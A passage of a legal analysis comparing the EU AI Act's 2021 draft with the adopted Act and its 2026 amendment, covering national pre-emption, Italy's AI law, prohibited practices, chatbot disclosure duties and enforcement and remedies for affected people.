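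Interviews with companies mainly show what companies prefer. The argument for uniform rules is also much stronger for high-risk systems, where Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius largely accept it, than for other systems. Where the EU sets no requirements, uniformity means that no member state has rules either. The EU might reasonably choose that because it thinks low-risk software should circulate freely, but legislators should then defend the choice as a decision to deregulate.

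*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the adopted Act's primary effect is probably to displace national regulation, and that its deregulatory effect "far outstrips its reregulatory scope". This supports the 2021 paper's conclusion that the draft might do more to deregulate than to raise standards. The article does not oppose harmonisation, but argues that people should recognise that the Act's purpose is to integrate the market and debate it on that basis. Cserne and colleagues had been more tentative. They saw uncertainty about what member states could still do, and thought that full harmonisation would seem to rule out legitimate national policies on lower-risk AI. Their view is not fully independent of the 2021 paper, since they cite Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius on the market framing.

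The best argument for a narrower reading comes from *Philip Morris*. The Court could hold that the Act fully harmonises only the matters it regulates, as it held for the EU rules on tobacco packaging. The adopted Act supports that reading more than the draft did.

### What the adopted Act changed

The legislators narrowed the definition of AI and dropped the list of techniques. Under the new definition, as quoted by Legal 500, an AI system operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the permit software only adds up points that officials fixed in advance, it is probably outside the Act, so the Act does not stop France from regulating it. A narrower definition of AI thus reduces EU protection but leaves more to national law.

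The adopted Act kept the draft's broad statement of purpose. Recital 1, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*, refers to preventing national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A recital does not bind on its own, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. But the adopted Act contains more explicit authorisations than the draft did.

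| Adopted Act | What member states may do | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(11) | Keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allow collective agreements that are | No |
| Article 5(5) | Pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification | Only a choice whether to authorise live use by police |
| Article 26(3) | Keep other duties for deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, for users |
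| Article 50(6) | Keep other transparency duties for deployers | No |

Article 50(6) gives the French rules the most support. The town is a deployer and the duty to explain its decisions is a transparency duty, so France now has a good argument that its law stands even for systems that are not high-risk. The clause does not mention providers, so if France required the supplier to design software that could produce explanations, it would again be uncertain whether that requirement could stand.

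Article 2(11) gives workers broader protection. The clause, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers national laws on employers' use of AI systems generally, so a state could require union consent before an employer introduces any AI tool, high-risk or not. But it provides only that "this Regulation" does not preclude such laws. An employer or software company could still challenge them under the free-movement rules, the danger Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrated with *Viking* and *Laval*.

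None of these clauses would protect Denmark's carbon limit. Recital 1 now lists environmental protection among the interests the Act protects, which makes it harder to argue that emissions are outside its field. If member states may restrict AI only where the Act explicitly authorises them, each specific authorisation in the new clauses also suggests that they have no general power to do so.

### Italy's law and the Commission's objections

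Italy was the first member state to pass a comprehensive national AI law, Law 132/2025, which entered into force on 10 October 2025. Member states must notify the Commission of certain draft technical rules so it can check them for barriers to trade. Italy notified its bill, and the Commission replied with a detailed opinion on 5 November 2024, according to Hogan Lovells.

*Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm written after the Italian Senate first approved the bill, lists three objections: that Italy's definitions could not depart from those in the AI Act; that the bill risked placing excessive obligations on the professions, the courts and healthcare; and that the two government agencies Italy had chosen as supervisors could not ensure full independence.

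JD Supra's *AI Watch* reports that Italy's bill originally had its own definition of AI, which parliament replaced with a reference to the Act after the Commission intervened. Italy did not give way on its choice of supervisors, however. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* notes that the final law still gives key functions to government agencies rather than independent authorities.

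Italy dealt with the objection about excessive obligations less directly. Article 3(5) of the Italian law rules out obligations beyond those in EU law, and Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* traces this limit to the Commission's scrutiny. Yet Article 13 still requires lawyers, accountants and other professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use, a duty that the AI Act does not impose in general. Italy could defend this as a transparency duty for deployers under Article 50(6) of the AI Act, or as a rule about professional conduct rather than AI systems, but neither defence fits easily with Article 3(5).

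The Italian case shows that pre-emption can work without a lawsuit. The Commission objected while the bill was still in parliament, and Italy wrote a limit on its own powers into the law. The case is weaker evidence of what the AI Act legally forbids, because it reflects the Commission's opinion, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Member states have also continued to legislate. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026), a post on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, reports that Germany's federal and state governments are making new rules as police adopt automated data analysis, using tools that the post regards as regularly high-risk under the AI Act. The 2026 amendment assumes that national laws will continue to apply alongside the Act. Under recital 4, the Commission and national authorities should prevent overlaps and "divergent enforcement" when they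 supervise sectoral and national laws. That wording fits partial harmonisation better than a complete ban on national rules, but it does not specify which rules a legislature may still pass.

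## Prohibitions, disclosure duties and enforcement

The draft Act also contained rules that drew little on product law, namely four prohibitions and three duties to disclose the use of AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that these rules would change much in practice, or that the product-safety authorities the draft put in charge could enforce them.

### Manipulation and social scoring

Two of the prohibitions concerned manipulation. One covered AI systems that used subliminal techniques, and the other systems that exploited weaknesses due to age or disability. Both applied only if the aim was to distort someone's behaviour and the likely result was physical or psychological harm to an individual.

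Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the Commission's examples of manipulation "border on the fantastical". One is a device that plays truck drivers an inaudible sound to keep them driving longer than is safe, and the other is a talking doll that encourages a child to try dangerous challenges. Real manipulation is usually more gradual. An app that keeps a teenager scrolling may cause damage over months, with no single event serious enough to count as harm. Intent is also hard to prove, because a vendor can sell a general tool and leave the customer to configure it. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already banned much commercial manipulation without requiring this kind of harm.

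The adopted Act relaxed the intent requirement. Article 5, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies if a system has the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. It also covers deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. However, the harm must now be "significant". A recital mentions harm that accumulates over time, which helps in the teenager's case, but someone must still show that the app caused the harm.

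The 2026 amendment took a different approach to sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a provider can break this ban without intending such use if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Nobody has to prove harm to a particular person. This largely closes the loophole for general tools, though only for this kind of content. The same approach would be harder to apply to manipulation in general, because the line between manipulation and ordinary advertising is harder to recognise than an intimate image.

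The third prohibition covered social scoring, but only by or for public authorities. It applied to "trustworthiness" scores that led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no clear reason to exclude private companies, which control services such as deliveries, telecommunications and transport. They also doubted that anyone could apply the context test. For example, credit card records and welfare support might count as the same context because both involve money.

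The adopted Act extends the ban on social scoring to private companies and no longer mentions trustworthiness, but it keeps the test of context. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help with interpretation but are not binding, and Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The Act also still requires the score to lead to the bad treatment. A vendor can therefore blame its customer, who can reply that the score was only one factor.

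### Facial recognition

The fourth prohibition barred police from using live biometric identification in public places, but member states could allow it for finding victims and missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage, for example to identify people who had attended a protest. The draft also did not ban live identification by anyone other than the police, although data protection law already made that very difficult.

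The ban also covered only use, so European companies could keep selling such systems to foreign governments. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave the example of the French company Idemia, formerly Morpho, which had sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police. They contrasted this with the manipulation bans, which covered sales too. That contrast may be weaker than they suggested, because both the draft and the adopted Act define "placing on the market" as first making a system available on the EU market. Even a ban on sales might therefore not stop a company from shipping a system directly to Shanghai.

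The adopted Act still bans only live use by police. It does add several safeguards and some new prohibitions:

- Police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. This makes it harder to obtain one broad authorisation for everyone on a list, a risk that the draft had left open.
- National authorities must report each year on its use, and the Commission must publish the combined figures. The draft had no such requirement.
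- Police who search recorded footage for a suspect will generally need approval from a court or an administrative authority, once the high-risk rules apply.
- Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.

In their joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities had called for a much broader rule, a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places. Member states may pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, but the EU-wide rule remains close to the Commission's draft.

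### Who has to disclose a chatbot?

The draft required providers to design chatbots so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. This rule was based on the assumption that a company assembled a chatbot and sold it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered whether this held for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Customers could send it prompts from other software through an API and use it to write posts for Twitter.

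It was unclear who the provider was in that case. OpenAI supplied a raw model that could write a fake law as easily as a news article, and the customer only typed a prompt. If OpenAI was the provider, it might have had to end every output with "#bot", which would make little sense for most uses, or somehow train the model to reveal that it was a machine, which seemed technically daunting. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested dropping the strict distinction between providers and users.

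The legislators kept the distinction and added a chapter requiring makers of general-purpose AI models to document them and give information to businesses that build on them. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that other software can detect that it is AI-generated.

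A shop that now connects a language model to its own customer-service account has put an AI system into service under its own name, so it is probably the provider and must ensure that customers know they are talking to a machine. If an employee instead copies a post from a ready-made assistant, the assistant's provider must have put a hidden mark in the text, though the mark may be hard to detect in so short a text. The shop has to add a visible notice only if the post informs the public on a matter of public interest and nobody has taken editorial responsibility for it, so an advertisement would usually need no notice. The adopted Act makes it much clearer who is responsible, but readers of the original Twitter example might still not know that a machine wrote it.

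A second problem, raised by models such as GPT-3, was that a customer who adapted a general model for a high-risk purpose could become a provider, with all a provider's duties, without knowing how the model worked. Article 25 of the adopted Act keeps this rule. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A welfare office that ignored that restriction and built a tool for assessing claimants could be left with the provider's duties and little help. Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of models to agree in writing on the help they will give, but a supplier that has ruled out the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

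The draft's other disclosure duties fell on users. An organisation using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people had to tell them, which data protection law largely required already. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that requiring only disclosure would legitimise emotion recognition, a technology with "little-to-no scientific basis". The adopted Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and relies on disclosure and the high-risk rules elsewhere.

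Users also had to label deepfakes. The definition was broad enough that it might have covered a computer-generated picture of a boardroom in a company brochure. The labelling duty was hard to enforce because an authority would first have to find out who had posted the image. Market surveillance law gave authorities powers over online services that helped to sell an unlawful product, but not clearly over platforms that only carried its output. The duty to mark output at the source makes detection easier but does not identify the person who posts it. The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply.

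### Product inspectors and welfare software

Under the draft, market surveillance authorities would have learned of problems mainly from the companies they supervised. They would also have had to look for deepfakes on social networks, judge whether an app was manipulative and examine the software behind welfare decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this work "far from product regulation".

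Unlike data protection authorities, the enforcing authorities had no guarantee of independence from government. One ministry might therefore have had to investigate another's welfare software. The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole law would take 1 to 25 extra full-time staff per member state, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought "dangerously optimistic". The larger data protection authorities had hundreds of employees.

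Article 70 of the adopted Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and to have enough staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but it does not specify how many. Data protection authorities, or bodies with equivalent independence, must supervise high-risk systems used in policing, border control and justice. This requirement does not cover welfare systems. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice rose from 6% of a company's worldwide turnover in the draft to 7% in the final text. Member states still decide how far public bodies can be fined, so a welfare office may face no fine.

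### A benefit claimant under three laws

Suppose a welfare office uses software to score people on whether they still qualify for benefits, and an official suspends a woman's payments because of her score. She thinks the software is wrong, and her options depend on which law she relies on.

| What she can do | Draft Act | Data protection law | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complain to an authority | No right | Yes | Yes, under Article 85 |
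| Go to court if the authority ignores her | No right | Yes | No right in the Act itself |
| Sue over a breach | No right in the Act itself | Yes | No right in the Act itself |
| Get an explanation | No right | Yes, for automated decisions | Yes, under Article 86, even if an official made the decision |

Under the draft, she could have written to the market surveillance authority, but it would have had to treat her letter only as information. She might also have argued in a national court that the provider's failure to meet a standard was negligent. Only those with duties under the draft could challenge the authority's decisions, so she could not have contested a refusal to investigate, although the software's provider could have contested a penalty.

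*Schrems* (2015) shows why the rights to complain to a regulator and go to court matter in data protection law. An Austrian law student complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, so he went to court, and the Court of Justice eventually struck down the agreement behind the transfers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the AI Act's enforcement would be even weaker than the GDPR's, which already suffered from inaction despite these rights.

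The adopted Act gives people a right to complain, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that they do not have to show a personal stake. But the provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, only requires authorities to take complaints "into account" and follow their own procedures. It sets no deadline and does not oblige authorities to investigate or to tell the person who complained the result. Market surveillance law already required authorities to have complaint procedures, so Article 85 adds less than its title suggests. The EU's timber regulation, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had offered as a model, goes a little further by stating that authorities should try to carry out checks when they receive substantiated concerns.

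There is a case for a weak right, because an authority with few staff could spend all its time on individual complaints and have none left for the most dangerous systems. The legislators also assumed that other laws would help people like the claimant, stating that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" (European Commission, *Recital 170*). This is largely true for the suspended payments, since she can appeal against the decision under national administrative law. It is less convincing for a software fault that affects thousands of people, few of whom know that it exists.

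The right to an explanation is the more useful addition. Under Article 86, the welfare office must explain the system's role and the main elements of its decision. The equivalent GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice widened that category in 2023 to include some scores that others rely on heavily. Article 86 also covers cases where an official makes the final decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR. An explanation may give the claimant grounds for an appeal, but it does not entitle her to a new decision.

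She may also have to wait for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right took effect on 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendment did not expressly postpone it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the welfare office could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. If the office started using its software before then and the design does not change significantly, the office has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

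### Where the new rights came from

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote a joint opinion of June 2021 in which the EU's data protection authorities called the absence of any reference to affected individuals "a blind spot in the Proposal".

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the law, proposed a right to complain in their draft report of April 2022. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included that right, as well as rights to take an inactive authority to court and to receive an explanation. The right to go to court was dropped in negotiations with the Council, although it most directly answered the paper's objection.

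BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for Article 86. The rights to complain and to go to court closely resembled those in the GDPR, so the Parliament had an obvious model even without the joint opinion or the paper.

### What outsiders can see and do

Under the draft, providers of most listed high-risk systems had to upload the instructions for use to the public database, except in policing, migration and border control. A company that built hiring software for its own use would have had to do the same, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected some firms to resist this by claiming trade secrets. But a journalist who found a suspicious system would have had no right to force an authority to act.

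The adopted Act extends registration to public authorities that use high-risk systems. A welfare office, for example, will have to register its use of such a system, so a claimant or journalist can find out about it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Providers must also register systems that have a listed use but that they consider harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. The 2026 amendment shortened these entries. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption, which an outsider would most need in order to challenge it.

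The final Act added a fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using a high-risk system, a welfare office must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and how it will handle complaints. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using hiring software does not have to do an assessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

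Article 77 gave equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has violated a right, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The 2026 amendment requires them to request documents through that authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. This could spare a small equality body from arguing with a large company, but it makes the body dependent on how quickly another authority works. The Council of the EU's text preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to approach companies directly.

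Article 110 lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, and has applied since 27 July 2026. It addresses the paper's criticism that the draft gave groups no rights. But the collective actions law protects consumers against businesses, so it would help people scored unfairly by a bank, though probably not those scored unfairly by a welfare office.

### Enforcement in late 2026

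Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and several were late. No EU-wide figures appear to be public on how many authorities are working, how many staff they have, or how many complaints they have received and cases they have opened. The Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 extra staff therefore remains untested. According to Uuk, national representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates enforcement, were still sharing early experiences with market surveillance and the prohibitions when they met on 18 November 2026.

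More power has meanwhile moved to the Commission's AI Office. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the office's new powers from 2 August 2026. The office alone now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems, impose fines and make a company's promises binding. The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office, subject to the normal EU budget process.

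This addresses part of the worry about inexperienced product inspectors, since one specialist office can build expertise that 27 national authorities might lack. It helps the benefit claimant less. If the welfare office used a system from a company that had also made the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the welfare office. People can complain to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, and the Office can pass a complaint to the right authority if the person agrees. The AI Office may investigate in response to a complaint but does not have to. If a national authority asks it to act, it must reply within four months and explain any refusal.

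The most visible enforcement so far concerns the rules on general-purpose models, which the draft did not contain. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that these rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU in an open letter to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.
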